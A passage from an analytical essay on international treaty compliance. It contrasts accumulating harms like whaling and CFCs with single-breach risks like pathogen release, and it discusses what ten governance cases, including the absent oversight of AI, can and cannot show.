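The explanations based on incentives (free riding, uncertain thresholds and shallow commitments) fit best when many countries add to a stock. One cheat among 190 equal states controls only about half a percent of the activity. Even full compliance does little good if limits are too loose. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention obeyed their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed anyway. Most environmental treaties do not deal adequately with cumulative effects, and few even mention them, according to *Cumulative effects assessment under the World Heritage and Ramsar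 regimes*.

A single breach can be decisive when nobody can recover what has escaped. If each of 190 states had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a disastrous release, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^190, or about 17 percent a year. An average compliance rate of 99.9 percent, which would be excellent for CFCs, would therefore be alarming for pathogens. Penalties are also less effective here, because they may deter a government but not a careless laboratory or someone who wants the catastrophe. Inspectors' access before a release matters more, so the work on inspection and dual-use technology is a better guide than the threshold games, in which everyone's efforts add up.

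Orbital debris and carbon dioxide are at first problems of accumulation, but past a threshold they may do irreversible harm. Rabitz's theory helps explain why governments may not act before that point.

### What ten cases cannot settle

Ten cases are too few to separate causes that occur together. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, and the table contains at most ten of them. The ozone treaty had majority voting, trade penalties, a fund, few producers, affordable substitutes and a pollutant that anyone could measure. Nobody can tell from this one success which of these features were necessary. The 1946 plan never began and AI has no oversight body, so only eight cases have a record. Those eight are not independent either. The founders of the OPCW modelled it on the IAEA, as Wasil and colleagues note, and American and Russian decisions shaped the outcome in most of the others.

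A strong inspectorate may also be partly a sign that the problem was already easier. Armies had largely lost interest in chemical weapons before governments agreed to thorough inspections. The detection times in the table cover only breaches that someone eventually found, and including any programme that is still secret would lengthen the average.

Comparisons are more informative when some conditions are held constant, as with CFCs and methyl bromide under the same treaty, or missiles and satellites between the same rivals. They help least with rare, irreversible events, for which a clean record is weak evidence of safety. The two official smallpox collections have gone 43 years without a known escape, but even if the risk of an escape were as high as 1 percent a year, there would be a 65 percent chance of such a record.
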